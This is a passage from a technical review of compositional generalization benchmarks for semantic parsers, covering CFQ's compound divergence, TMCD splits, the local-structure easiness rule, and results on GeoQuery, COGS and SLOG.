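| Knowledge | 194 | Supply facts that the other rules need | Give Freebase's name for the relation between a director and a film |

The grammar rules work like those of a synchronous grammar, except that they produce a logical form, which the other rules then turn into a query. The generator records every rule application, and the dependencies between them, as a graph. A given combination of rules has the same graph in every question where it occurs.

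The generator then runs the query on Freebase to find names that fit the question, and drops the question if there are none. Keysers and colleagues sampled from the remaining questions to get varied combinations of rules and an even spread of complexity. The dataset has 239,357 questions. Their queries follow 34,921 patterns when names and relations are masked, compared with 751 in ATIS.

### Atoms and compounds

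Keysers and colleagues call the individual rules atoms. A compound is a connected piece of the graph, or in other words a combination of rules that the generator used together. They illustrate the idea with four questions:

| Training | Test |
|---|---|
| Who directed Inception? | Who produced Inception? |
| Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger? | Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger? |

The training and test sets contain the same verbs, names and question patterns equally often, but "who" occurs with "directed" only in the training set and with "produced" only in the test set.

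Small compounds lie inside larger ones, so a simple count would include some combinations twice. The researchers therefore give each compound a weight, which is one minus the share of its occurrences that fall inside the larger compound that most often contains it. If that share is 60%, the weight is 0.4. A compound that always appears inside the same larger one gets a weight of zero.

### The divergence formula

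To compare the training and test sets, Keysers and colleagues use the Chernoff coefficient, a measure of how far two distributions overlap. If p is an item's share of the training set and q its share of the test set, then:

```
C_α(P, Q) = sum over all items of  p^α × q^(1 − α)

atom divergence     = 1 − C_0.5(training atoms, test atoms)
compound divergence = 1 − C_0.1(training compounds, test compounds)
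```

If the two distributions are identical, the coefficient is 1, so the divergence is 0. If they share no items, every product is 0, so the divergence is 1.

A toy dataset shows why α differs between atoms and compounds. Suppose there are two question patterns, "who" and "did", and two verbs, "direct" and "produce". This gives four compounds, and the example ignores their weights. Here are three ways of dividing such a dataset:

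| Split | Set | who + direct | who + produce | did + direct | did + produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | training | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| A | test | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| B | training | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | test | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | training | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | test | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

In all three splits, each pattern and each verb occurs in half of the questions on both sides, so the atom divergence is 0. For split B, the compound divergence is:

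```
C_0.1 = 0.5^0.1 × 0.25^0.9 + 0 + 0 + 0.5^0.1 × 0.25^0.9
      = 0.268 + 0.268 = 0.536

compound divergence = 1 − 0.536 = 0.464
```

The same calculation gives 0.153 for split A and 1 for split C. Split A has low divergence because every test compound also occurs in training, even if some are rare. In split B, half of the test questions use a compound that never occurs in training, which makes it a better test of composition.

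Setting α to 0.5 would reverse their order, giving 0.40 for A and 0.29 for B. The lower α works because 0.05 to the power of 0.1 is still 0.74, while zero to any positive power is zero. A rare compound therefore counts almost as much as a common one, and only a missing compound makes a large difference. Atoms should have the same frequencies in both sets, so Keysers and colleagues chose α = 0.5 for them, which treats the two sets alike.

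### Searching for a split

Keysers and colleagues maximize the compound divergence while keeping the atom divergence at or below 0.02, so that a parser does not fail merely because it saw too little of a rule in training. SCAN's "jump" test, by comparison, has an atom divergence of 0.08.

The splitting algorithm starts with two empty sets and adds one example at a time to either training or test. At each step, it picks the example that keeps both divergences closest to their targets, and it sometimes removes an earlier choice. Because the first example is random, repeated runs produce different splits. CFQ includes three with maximum compound divergence, called MCD1, MCD2 and MCD3. Each has about 96,000 training examples and 12,000 test examples.

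They also measured the divergence of other kinds of split on CFQ:

| Split | Atom divergence | Compound divergence | Test query patterns found in training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 73 |
| Template | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0 |
| Query length | 0.033 | 0.176 | 0 |
| MCD1 to MCD3 | 0.020 | 0.694–0.713 | 2–8 |

By this measure, the template split is almost the same as a random split, although none of its test patterns occur in training. As in COVR, holding out templates at random probably left most combinations of rules in training.

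### The first results

Keysers and colleagues trained three networks from scratch. The Universal Transformer in the table is a Transformer variant that applies the same layer repeatedly.

| Network | Random split (%) | Average of the MCD splits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4 | 14.9 |
| Transformer | 98.5 | 17.9 |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0 | 18.9 |

Unclear wording and scoring errors can explain very little of this drop, since the networks got nearly everything right on the random split. On MCD1, queries that were equivalent to the reference but written differently made up less than 2% of the test set.

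The researchers also made splits with intermediate divergences, and accuracy fell as divergence rose. Compound divergence explained between 81% and 88% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the network. Differences in length between training and test examples explained only 11% to 22%.

The most common error was to leave out part of the query. For example, all three networks got the question "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?" wrong in every run. One network's query checked that the director had directed both films and edited M0, but not that he had edited M1. The training set had 1,432 questions of this form with two verbs and 909 with two objects, but none with both.

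More data of the same kind would probably not have helped much, since the gains had largely levelled off by about 80,000 training examples.

### Pre-training in 2020 and 2026

Those networks had no pre-training. Furrer and colleagues added pre-training in 2020, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The table compares those scores with results from *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026).

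| Year | Model | Average of the MCD splits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | T5-Small without pre-training | 21.4 |
| 2020 | T5-Small | 28.0 |
| 2020 | T5-Base | 31.2 |
| 2020 | T5-11B | 40.9 |
| 2020 | T5-11B, simplified queries | 42.1 |
| 2026 | Qwen-2.5-7B | 78.7 |
| 2026 | Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1 |
| 2026 | Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning | 83.9 |

The simplified queries remove a mismatch between SPARQL and English. "Did M0 and M1 direct M2 and M3?" needs four conditions in SPARQL, one for each pair of director and film. Furrer and colleagues trained models to write a single condition instead, `{M0, M1} directed {M2, M3}`, which a program can expand afterwards. This clearly helped a Transformer without pre-training. For T5-11B, the gain of 1.2 points is well within the margin of error.

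Furrer and colleagues also tested CGPS, a network designed for SCAN. It scored 98.8% on SCAN's "jump" test but only 7.1% on the MCD splits of CFQ, about half the plain LSTM's score. The jump test mostly requires a network to substitute one word for another, and few of CFQ's held-out questions are that simple.

By 2026, ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B achieved almost twice the best score from 2020. Size alone cannot explain the improvement, because the Llama model has fewer parameters than T5-11B. Furrer and colleagues had suggested pre-training on query languages as well as English, and newer language models have learned from a lot of code, but neither study isolates the effect of such training.

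Reinforcement learning contributed only 2.8 of the points. In Fu and Liu's method, the fine-tuned model writes eight queries for each training question, and training favours the ones that score above the group's average. The score depends on how many of the right entities and relations a query contains and how well its structure matches the reference. Rewarding only exact matches worked nearly as well (83.1%).

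Fu and Liu don't report random-split scores. If their best model would score at least as high on a random split as the 2019 networks did, it still loses about 14 points or more on the MCD splits.

### TMCD: the same idea for human-written questions

CFQ's method needs a record of how each question was generated, which human-written questions lack. Shaw and colleagues therefore took atoms and compounds from the program alone and kept the same formula for compound divergence. In GeoQuery's programs, for example, `longest` and `river` are atoms and `longest(river)` is a compound. Shaw and colleagues call the result a TMCD split, for "target maximum compound divergence", because the program is the parser's target.

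The CFQ algorithm starts from a random split and swaps examples until every atom occurs at least once in training. It then swaps pairs of examples when doing so raises the compound divergence, and stops when it can find no more such swaps.

This condition on atoms is weaker than CFQ's, since a single occurrence is enough. On the GeoQuery split made this way, over half of T5-Base's errors involved a symbol with only one training example, so the split tests how well a parser learns rare symbols as well as how it combines familiar ones.

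Some errors do seem to come from new combinations. In 26% of the wrong programs, the first mistake came where the correct symbol had never followed the preceding two symbols in training. Shaw and colleagues suggest that T5 had overfit to the sequences in its training data.

The divergences are also much smaller than in CFQ, at 0.19 for GeoQuery and 0.18 for Spider. They are not directly comparable because the compounds are of different kinds, but GeoQuery also has only 880 questions, which gives the algorithm far less to choose from.

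### One model, four verdicts

Shaw and colleagues added a template, a TMCD and a length split to GeoQuery's existing standard split. In the length split, the test programs are longer than those in training. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, later trained several models on all four. The table gives exact match for two of them, with the divergences that Shaw and colleagues measured:

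| GeoQuery split | Compound divergence | T5 (%) | LSTM without pre-training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.03 | 92.5 | 74.0 |
| Template | 0.07 | 91.0 | 46.5 |
| TMCD | 0.19 | 54.1 | 35.8 |
| Length | 0.17 | 41.1 | 18.5 |

T5 loses only 1.5 points on the template split but 38 on the TMCD split of the same dataset, so testing on the template split alone would suggest that new combinations hardly affect it. Shaw and colleagues had found much the same with T5-Base, although their template-split score was slightly lower (87.0%). Their hybrid of T5 and a grammar raised the TMCD score by only about two points.

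The choice of split also affects comparisons between models. T5 leads the LSTM by 44.5 points on the template split but by 18.3 on the TMCD split. Sun and colleagues compared how 18 splits of four datasets rank six kinds of model. The average rank correlation between two splits was 0.22, compared with 0.76 between repeated runs on the same split. Using the same splitting method on two datasets did not make the rankings agree much better.

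The length split is harder for T5 than the TMCD split, although its divergence is slightly lower. Shaw and colleagues found that T5 rarely generated programs much longer than the longest one in training, a problem that compound divergence does not measure.

On Spider, the TMCD split has more than twice the divergence of the template split (0.18 against 0.08), but T5-Base scored about the same on both (60.9% and 59.3%). Missing symbols lowered the template score by only about two points, so they do not explain the similar scores. Divergence is therefore a poor guide to the relative difficulty of splits made by different methods.

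### Equal divergence, unequal difficulty

Even splits from the same method can differ greatly. CFQ's three MCD splits have almost the same divergence, but every model in the table below does much better on the first:

| | MCD1 | MCD2 | MCD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound divergence | 0.694 | 0.713 | 0.704 |
| Universal Transformer (%) | 37.4 | 8.1 | 11.3 |
| T5-11B, simplified queries (%) | 61.6 | 31.3 | 33.3 |
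| Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning (%) | 92.1 | 76.2 | 83.4 |
| Stanza, dependency parsing (%) | 96.6 | 71.4 | 56.8 |

The last row comes from Goodwin, Reddy and colleagues' *Compositional Generalization in Dependency Parsing* (2021). They wanted to know whether the questions themselves make some splits harder, apart from the difficulty of writing SPARQL, so they replaced the queries with dependency parses. These link each word to the word it depends on, such as a subject to its verb. They wrote a grammar that covers all of CFQ's questions, derived the correct parses from it, and trained Stanza, a widely used dependency parser, on 22 of the original splits. The table shows the share of questions in which Stanza got every link between content words right, which was 99.9% on the random split.

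Higher divergence generally made parsing harder, by about 2.9 points for each increase of 0.1. But the splits with a divergence of 0.4 were easier than those at 0.2 and 0.3, and the three MCD splits were 40 points apart.

Goodwin and colleagues tested two possible explanations by comparing the three MCD splits. The splits were nearly alike in how far the frequencies of simple and complex constructions shifted between training and test, and in how many test constructions were missing from training.

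A few constructions seem to matter more. The researchers used a statistical model to find those that best predicted Stanza's errors. When they removed all test questions containing any of five constructions, the score on MCD2 rose from 71.4% to 92.5%. Doing the same with seven constructions raised the MCD3 score from 56.8% to 93.1%. These increases are less impressive than they look, because the researchers had picked the constructions for their link to errors, and on MCD3 they removed more than half of the test set.

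Stanza also may not have the same difficulties as a semantic parser. It did worst on MCD3, while the Universal Transformer did worst on MCD2. Goodwin and colleagues found no strong relation between Stanza's errors and those of a Transformer that generates queries.

One group of constructions suggests why splits with equal divergence can differ so much. In questions such as "Was an art director of Palm County a person?", "was" is followed by two noun phrases. Three common forms of this construction are missing from training in both MCD2 and MCD3, and all three predict errors there. The MCD1 training set contains one of the three, 367 times, and Stanza had no particular trouble with any of them on that split, including the two it had never seen. Having a similar construction in training seems to have been enough. Compound divergence does not reflect this, because it counts a missing compound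 the same way whether or not training contains something similar. Bogin and colleagues later compared TMCD with a predictor of failure based on local structures, in which similarity to the training programs is central.

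## Which held-out examples models get wrong

Compound divergence gives one number for a whole split, so it does not show which test examples a parser will fail on. Bogin and colleagues pooled the test sets of their compositional splits of COVR, Overnight, Schema2QA and ATIS, recorded which examples each model got right, and looked for a property of the programs that separates successes from failures.

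### Four models, often the same failures

They first checked whether T5-Base, T5-Large, BART-Base and BART-Large fail on the same examples. The four models agree on an example if they all get it right or all get it wrong. Some agreement is due to chance, especially when accuracy is high. If the models made their mistakes independently, with accuracies p₁ to p₄, the expected rate would be:

```
chance agreement = p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)
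```

For Overnight's generated wording, this gives 0.134 + 0.024, or 15.8%. The observed rate was 86.8%.

| Dataset | All four agree (%) | All four agree by chance (%) | At least three agree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVR | 82.5 | 57.1 | 94.5 |
| Overnight, generated wording | 86.8 | 15.8 | 96.2 |
| Overnight, human wording | 76.9 | 29.3 | 93.5 |
| Schema2QA | 75.3 | 47.0 | 93.1 |
| ATIS | 85.6 | 36.7 | 96.4 |

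Bogin and colleagues concluded that the difficulty of an example depends mostly on the example and the training set, not on the model. The column for all four models supports this much better than the last column. If the models' results on COVR were independent, the last column would show about 92%, close to the observed 94.5%.

Much of the agreement between models on COVR also concerns easy examples. The published figures imply that all four models failed together on between 1.3% and 7.3% of the COVR examples, while the average model failed on 13%. At most 56% of an average model's failures were therefore shared by all four. Even 1.3% is far more than the 0.03% expected if the models made mistakes independently. On Overnight's generated wording, the same calculation implies that all four failed together on roughly 31% to 35% of examples, while the average model failed on 40%, so most failures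 were shared by all four.

### Small connected pieces of a program

Bogin and colleagues suspected that models fail when a test program contains a local structure that no training program has. They use a program tree with links between siblings and add a root above the top symbol, so that the symbol a program starts with also counts as part of a structure.

The table lists the kinds of structure, with examples from `count(filter(black, find(dog)))`:

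| Symbols | Kind of structure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Parent and child | `count`, `filter` |
| 2 | Two neighbouring siblings | `black`, `find` |
| 3 | Chain of parent, child and grandchild | `count`, `filter`, `find` |
| 3 | Parent with two neighbouring children | `filter` with `black` and `find` |
| 3 | Three siblings in a row | none |
| 4 | Chain of four | `count`, `filter`, `find`, `dog` |
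| 4 | Parent, child and two neighbouring grandchildren | `count`, `filter` with `black` and `find` |
| 4 | Parent with three neighbouring children | none |
| 4 | Four siblings in a row | none |

`count` and `find` do not form a structure by themselves, because only `filter` connects them. When the researchers use structures of up to three or four symbols, they include all the smaller ones.

### Similar symbols and the easiness rule

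A model may still get an example right when its structure is missing from training, if training contains a similar structure. Bogin and colleagues call two structures similar only if they have the same shape and differ in at most one symbol. The structures are then as similar as the two symbols that differ.

Two symbols are similar if they occur in the same surroundings. For each symbol, the researchers collect its parents, children, left siblings and right siblings in the training programs. For each kind of neighbour, they divide the number that the two symbols share by the number of distinct ones they have between them. The similarity is the average of these fractions, leaving out any kind of neighbour that neither symbol has.

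Their example compares `exists` with `most`, another symbol in COVR, and ignores siblings for brevity:

| Neighbours | Shared | Distinct | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 2 (`and`, `or`) | 2 | 100% |
| Children | 1 (`find`) | 2 | 50% |
| Average | | | 75% |

A program is as easy as its hardest structure, and a structure is as easy as its closest match in training:

```
easiness(program) = min  over structures s in the program
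                    max  over structures t in training
                    similarity(s, t)
```

Suppose the second child in the example is `filter`, which occurs under `most` in training but never under `exists`. A test program with `exists` above `filter` contains an unseen pair. If the closest training pair is `most` above `filter`, the similarity is 0.75. If the program's other pairs all occur in training, each has a similarity of 1, and the program's easiness is 0.75. A second unseen pair with a similarity of 0.2 would lower the easiness to 0.2. A program whose pairs all occur in training has an easiness of 1, even if its template is new.

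### Ranking the test examples

To test the rule, Bogin and colleagues called an example easy if at least three of the four models got it right and hard if at least three got it wrong. They discarded ties, which made up 3.6% to 6.9% of the examples.

They measured the rule's success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen easy example has a higher easiness score than a randomly chosen hard one, with ties counting half. A perfect rule gets 100% and random scores get about 50%.

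| Rule | COVR | Overnight, generated | Overnight, human | Schema2QA | ATIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structures of 2 symbols | 93.3 | 84.6 | 67.9 | 78.9 | 75.8 |
| Up to 3 symbols | 93.1 | 91.0 | 74.8 | 81.6 | 78.7 |
| Up to 4 symbols | 92.1 | 88.0 | 78.4 | 79.9 | 81.4 |
| 2 symbols, no siblings | 91.9 | 78.0 | 65.8 | 75.9 | 67.7 |
| 2 symbols, no parent-child pairs | 77.2 | 69.6 | 59.7 | 61.0 | 64.1 |
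| 2 symbols, no similarity | 85.1 | 82.3 | 67.2 | 79.0 | 73.5 |
| Neighbours in the program string | 88.5 | 58.2 | 52.4 | 69.7 | 69.9 |
| Program length | 49.7 | 45.9 | 55.3 | 43.4 | 47.4 |
| Random scores | 50.5 | 49.5 | 51.6 | 48.2 | 49.2 |

With the best size for each dataset, the AUC ranges from 78.4% to 93.3%. The researchers compared the sizes on the same test examples, so these AUCs may be slightly too high. With a fixed limit of three symbols, the range is 74.8% to 93.1%.

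On template and grammar splits, program length is no better than chance at predicting which examples models get wrong. The researchers compared each test program with the longest one in training and scored longer programs as harder. Their splits do not deliberately hold out long programs, so this result does not conflict with the steep drops in accuracy on length splits of ATIS and GeoQuery.

The string-based rule uses pairs of consecutive symbols in the model's output program. In `filter(black, find(dog))`, for instance, `filter` is the parent of `find` in the tree, but `black` comes between them in the string. Although the models were trained on strings, unseen tree pairs predict their failures better than unseen string pairs, especially on Overnight.

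Similarity matters mainly on COVR, where ignoring it lowers the AUC from 93.3% to 85.1%. Bogin and colleagues attribute this to the grammar splits, which often hold out some members of a group of similar symbols and leave others in training. On the three datasets with template splits, ignoring similarity makes little difference.

### The first wrong symbol

If unseen pairs cause the failures, the output should go wrong where the model has to write one. This happened in an example that Bogin and colleagues give from COVR, a sentence stating that either there are more dogs than white animals or there is a dog. Its program is:

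```
or(gt(count(find(dog)), count(filter(white, find(animal)))),
   exists(find(dog)))
```

The training set contained no program with `exists` under `or`. All four models wrote the program correctly up to `exists`, where each made a different mistake. T5-Base wrote `there`, BART-Base wrote `ists`, T5-Large wrote `eq`, and BART-Large wrote `with_relation`.

Bogin and colleagues examined the wrong outputs whose reference program contained an unseen pair of symbols. On COVR, 76.5% of these outputs first went wrong at the second symbol of an unseen pair, compared with 45.1% on ATIS, 31.8% on Schema2QA and 28.4% on Overnight.

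The researchers call this strong evidence, but it is much stronger for COVR than for the other datasets, where most errors started elsewhere. The counting rule is also loose, because the first symbol of the pair only has to occur somewhere earlier in the program, and there is no chance rate to compare the count with.

### Predicting how hard a split is

Bogin and colleagues scored each split by averaging the easiness of its test examples, and compared this score with compound divergence. They calculated how strongly each measure correlates with the four models' average accuracy across 124 splits of COVR and 50 splits of Overnight's generated wording. They reversed the sign of the divergence so that a higher correlation is better for both measures.

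| Measure | COVR | Overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Easiness, 2 symbols | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Easiness, up to 3 symbols | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Easiness, up to 4 symbols | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Compound divergence (TMCD) | 0.36 | 0.60 |

On COVR, easiness with two symbols explains about 62% of the variation in accuracy (0.79 squared), compared with 13% for divergence.

The comparison may understate how well divergence predicts accuracy. Bogin and colleagues calculated divergence with α = 0.5, which they describe as the original value. But Keysers and colleagues used 0.5 only for atoms and chose 0.1 for compounds, to give missing compounds more weight. The easiness rule also depends on missing structures, so divergence might have predicted accuracy better with the lower value.

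### Holding out similar structures together

So far, the researchers had only explained failures on existing splits. They then used the rule to build new splits that should be hard.

Each split starts with one structure and holds out every example that contains it or a similar structure. To remove as many related structures from training as possible, the similarity threshold is set as low as it can go while every test symbol still occurs in training and the test set contains at most 30% of the templates. Splits that the easiness rule does not rate as hard are discarded.

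As a control, they made splits that hold out only a random half of the similar structures. The test programs still contain unseen pairs, but training now has similar ones. The table gives the average exact match of the four models, with the standard deviation across all splits and models:

| Split | COVR (%) | Overnight, generated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random templates | 94.6 ± 21.7 | 54.2 ± 25.7 |
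| Similar pairs held out, with siblings | 32.8 ± 43.6 | 23.1 ± 33.6 |
| Similar pairs held out, parent-child only | 19.7 ± 34.6 | 8.4 ± 15.8 |
| Half of the similar parent-child pairs held out | 92.6 ± 20.0 | 38.6 ± 32.4 |

On COVR, holding out all similar parent-child pairs lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 19.7%. With half of them left in training, accuracy was 92.6%, almost as high as on random templates, so an unseen pair alone did little harm when training contained similar pairs. This is better evidence for the rule than the AUC scores, because the researchers deliberately changed the training set and accuracy changed as the rule predicts.

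On Overnight, leaving half of the pairs in training raised the score from 8.4% to 38.6%, still well below the 54.2% on random templates. Similar pairs helped much less than they did on COVR. Leaving more pairs in training also means more training examples, which may account for part of the gain on both datasets.

The large standard deviations mean that the averages do not describe a typical split. The 19.7% on COVR comes from only 16 scores, for four models on four splits. If all four models scored 80% on one split and zero on the other three, the average would be 20% and the standard deviation 34.6 points, almost exactly the published result. The rule can therefore be badly wrong about individual splits, even though the splits it rates as hard are much harder on average.

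Local structures can also help in choosing training examples, since a sample that covers more of them leaves fewer gaps.

### A parser that builds programs from phrases

Agreement between the four models is limited evidence that difficulty lies in the data, because all four are pre-trained Transformers that generate a program as a string. Bogin and colleagues also tested the rule on their BERT model with an LSTM decoder, which is still a sequence-to-sequence model. The best AUC for predicting its failures was between 72.8% and 85.8% on COVR, ATIS and both versions of Overnight, but only 60.9% on Schema2QA.

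Herzig and Berant (2020), in *Span-based Semantic Parsing for Compositional Generalization*, built a different kind of parser. It assigns a category to every span of words in the sentence. The category can be a name or function from the database, "join", or "no meaning". In a question containing "New York borders", the parser should label "New York" with the state and "borders" with the function `next_to_1`. It should label the whole phrase "join", which gives:

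```
next_to_1(stateid('new york'))
```

A search algorithm then finds the highest-scoring tree of spans, and fixed rules compute the program from the bottom up. A type system determines which part is the function and which is its argument. The network never has to generate a familiar function after an unfamiliar one, because the rules combine them.

Most datasets do not record which words produced which part of a program, so during training the parser searches for the best tree that gives the correct program and learns from that tree. Another rule handles phrases whose related words are separated, as when "most" comes between "people" and "state".

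Herzig and Berant compared this parser with several sequence-to-sequence models. The table shows answer accuracy on GeoQuery and on CLEVR, a generated dataset of questions about coloured shapes. CLOSURE is a compositional test set for CLEVR, with seven new question templates that combine familiar kinds of description.

| Parser | GeoQuery, standard | GeoQuery, template | GeoQuery, length | CLEVR | CLOSURE |
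|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM limited to valid programs | 72.1 | 54.0 | 24.6 | 100 | 51.3 |
| BERT with an LSTM decoder | 81.1 | 49.6 | 26.1 | 100 | 56.4 |
| BART-Base | 87.1 | 67.0 | 19.3 | 100 | 51.5 |
| Span-based parser | 86.1 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 96.7 | 98.8 |
| Span-based parser, no hand-written lexicon | 78.9 | 65.9 | 41.4 | 99.3 | 88.6 |

The span-based parser lost only 4 points on GeoQuery's template split and none on CLOSURE, although it trained on 10,000 CLEVR examples and the other models trained on 695,000. It did better because it ties each part of the program to a phrase in the sentence. The LSTM in the first row could only write programs that follow the programming language's grammar, and this constraint barely helped it with new combinations.

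Part of the span-based parser's gain on GeoQuery came from a hand-written lexicon, which gives up to two phrases for each database symbol. Without the lexicon, the parser scored slightly below BART on the template split. The fairest baseline is the model with the same BERT encoder. It lost 39% of its accuracy on new templates, while the span-based parser without the lexicon lost 16%.

The GeoQuery figures also need some caution. *On graph-based reentrancy-free semantic parsing* (2023) reports that the script earlier work used to compare GeoQuery answers has several bugs that inflate accuracy. It is unclear whether the bugs favoured one kind of parser.

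The structure that helps this parser also limits it, because the parser assumes that each symbol in a program corresponds to one phrase in the sentence. Herzig and Berant give a counterexample from SQL, the question "What is the minimum, and maximum age of all singers from France?" The query uses `age` twice and needs the column `country`, which the question does not name. The parser would have even more trouble with the joins in ATIS.

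### New words and new structures in COGS

COGS, a generated dataset of English sentences with logical forms, tests 21 kinds of generalisation separately. In 18 of them, a familiar word appears in a familiar structure where training never had it. For example, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject in training and as an object in the test set. The other three kinds require new structures:

| Change | Training | Test |
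|---|---|---|
| Modified subject | Noah ate the cake on the plate. | The cake on the table burned. |
| Nested phrases | Up to two prepositional phrases inside one another | 3 to 12 |
| Nested clauses | Shallow nesting of "that" clauses | Deeper nesting |

In *Compositional generalization with a broad-coverage semantic parser*, Weißenhorn, Donatelli and Koller (2022) tested the AM parser on COGS. The parser predicts a small piece of meaning for each word and a tree that connects the words. Fixed operations then combine the pieces by filling an empty argument slot or attaching a modifier.

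*Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (Yao and Koller, 2022) added results for BART and T5. The table combines results from the two studies and includes a sequence-to-sequence model by Akyürek and Andreas that both studies cite. Scores are exact match in percent.

| Parser | Modified subject | Nested clauses | Nested phrases | Familiar words in new positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
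| BART-Base | 0 | 0 | 12 | 91 |
| T5-Base | 0 | 0 | 9 | 97 |
| Akyürek and Andreas, standard training set | 0 | 0 | 1 | 96 |
| AM parser, standard training set | 72 | 100 | 97 | 76 |
| AM parser, larger training set | 78 | 100 | 99 | 99 |

With the standard training set, the AM parser did far better than Akyürek and Andreas's model on new structures but 20 points worse on familiar words in new positions. Their overall scores, 78% and 82%, barely reflect that the two parsers fail on different examples. Training on the larger set, which has many more examples of the tested words, fixed most of the AM parser's errors on those words.

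The AM parser in these rows uses BERT and also receives the distance between words. Without the distance, its score on nested phrases falls from 97% to 36% with the standard training set, so built-in composition was not enough to determine which noun a phrase belongs to. COGS always attaches a phrase to the noun directly before it, and distance makes this convention easy to learn.

Length cannot explain all the failures of BART and T5, since sentences with modified subjects are as long as those in training. In "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", for example, T5 made the tray an argument of "screamed", a pattern that fits training sentences with modified objects. Yao and Koller also found that a small classifier could recover the sentence structure from BART's internal representation, so BART's encoder represents the structure, but its decoder does not learn to use it for new combinations.

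Changing the training data, like changing the parser, can remove the failures. Yao and Koller cite a system by Qiu and colleagues that trains T5 on additional examples recombined by a grammar. It scores 100% on every kind of generalisation in COGS, but T5 still handles nesting only to the depth found in the added examples.

### Structured parsers fail on different examples

SLOG extends COGS with 17 kinds of new structure. Two recent BERT-based parsers by Zichao Wei show how much the failures depend on a parser's design. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) trains a small network to combine neighbouring words step by step. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) uses fixed rules that, unlike the AM parser's operations, distinguish arguments on the left of a word from those on its right.

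| Kind of test sentence | T5 | AM parser | Learned rules | Fixed rules with direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase modifies the subject | 0.8 | 57.6 | 0.0 | 92.8 |
| Relative clause about an indirect object | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 96.9 |
| "That" clauses nested 5 to 12 deep | 5.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 17.7 |
| Question about what someone gave | 98.5 | 29.4 | 0.0 | 96.3 |
| All 17 kinds | 40.6 | 70.8 | 67.3 | 75.9 |

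No parser in the table is best on every row. T5 leads on questions about what someone gave, such as "What did a mouse award to a girl?" Wei's parsers were scored slightly differently from the other two, but not enough to explain such large differences.

Scores also depend on chance in training. Over ten runs with the same data and design, the parser with directional rules had a standard deviation of nearly 35 points on sentences with deeply nested clauses. Replacing BERT with a stronger encoder raised the parser's average on these sentences to 64.8% and its overall score to 90.7%.

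The errors of the parser with learned rules come closest to fitting the idea that missing combinations determine which examples fail. This parser scored 41.4% on questions with modified nouns, compared with 55.6% for the AM parser. Wei divided these 1,000 questions into ten patterns and found that the parser with learned rules got every question right in six patterns and none right in the other four. All the failures were questions about the object of an active verb, where the verb lacks an argument that it always has in training. The division suits this parser especially well because it uses the same grammatical types that the parser was trained to predict.

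Designing a model for composition does not guarantee better results. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, one such model, Neural-BTG, scored 53.5% on GeoQuery's template split, below a plain Transformer without pre-training (56.7%). On COGS's generalisation set, it scored 2.8%, while T5 scored 82.9%.

Even similar models can score very differently on the same test. On SCAN's "jump" test, Sun and colleagues measured 95.0% for T5 and 0.4% for BART, although agreement between these two model families had suggested that difficulty lies in the data. Results also depend on how a model is used. Levy and colleagues gave Codex, a large language model trained on code, 24 random training examples in its prompt. It scored 69.4% on COVR-10, where fine-tuned T5 scored 21.5%, but only 49.7% on GeoQuery's template splits, where T5 scored 85.9%.

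Bogin and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds for similar models fine-tuned in the same way on their datasets. The training programs are a good guide to which examples those models will get wrong, but the same unseen pair may cause no difficulty for a parser that combines phrases by fixed rules.

### What the easiness rule leaves out

The rule compares programs and ignores the sentence, so it gives every paraphrase of a program the same score, even when a parser understands one and fails on another. The effect shows in Overnight, where the generated and human-worded sentences have the same programs and splits. With structures of up to three symbols, the AUC is 91.0% for the generated sentences and 74.8% for the human ones. Bogin and colleagues attribute the lower figures on human-worded data to ambiguity, the difficulty of matching words to symbols, and scoring faults. They warn that the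 rule may not work on datasets where models already do badly on a random split.

The rule also ignores how often a structure appears in the training data. A pair that occurs once counts as fully familiar, just like one that occurs a thousand times. T5-Base makes many errors on rare symbols in GeoQuery, which suggests that rare pairs should not count as fully familiar.

Finally, the rule needs the correct program for each test sentence. Researchers have these programs, so they can use the rule to analyse a test set or build a harder one. A deployed parser receives only the sentence, so it would have to predict a program before anyone could estimate how likely that prediction is to be wrong.

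## Why a random test set misses these failures

A random test set contains some of the programs that parsers get wrong, but usually too few to change the overall score much.

### A small share of the average

Let u be the share of test examples whose program has a structure that is absent from training. The score on the whole test set is a weighted average:

```
score = (1 − u) × accuracy on familiar structures
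            + u × accuracy on new structures
```

Suppose u is 2%, and a parser gets 98% of the familiar structures right but only 20% of the new ones:

```
0.98 × 98%  +  0.02 × 20%  =  96.04% + 0.40%  =  96.4%
```

A parser that handled new structures as well as familiar ones would score 98%, so failing on four out of five new structures lowers the score by only 1.6 points. The test set in ATIS's question split has 444 questions. With that many questions, a score this high has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so a 1.6-point drop is hard to tell from chance.

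The average can also rank parsers in the wrong order. A second parser that gets 97% of familiar structures and 60% of new ones right scores 96.3%, just below the first parser, although it is three times as accurate on new structures.

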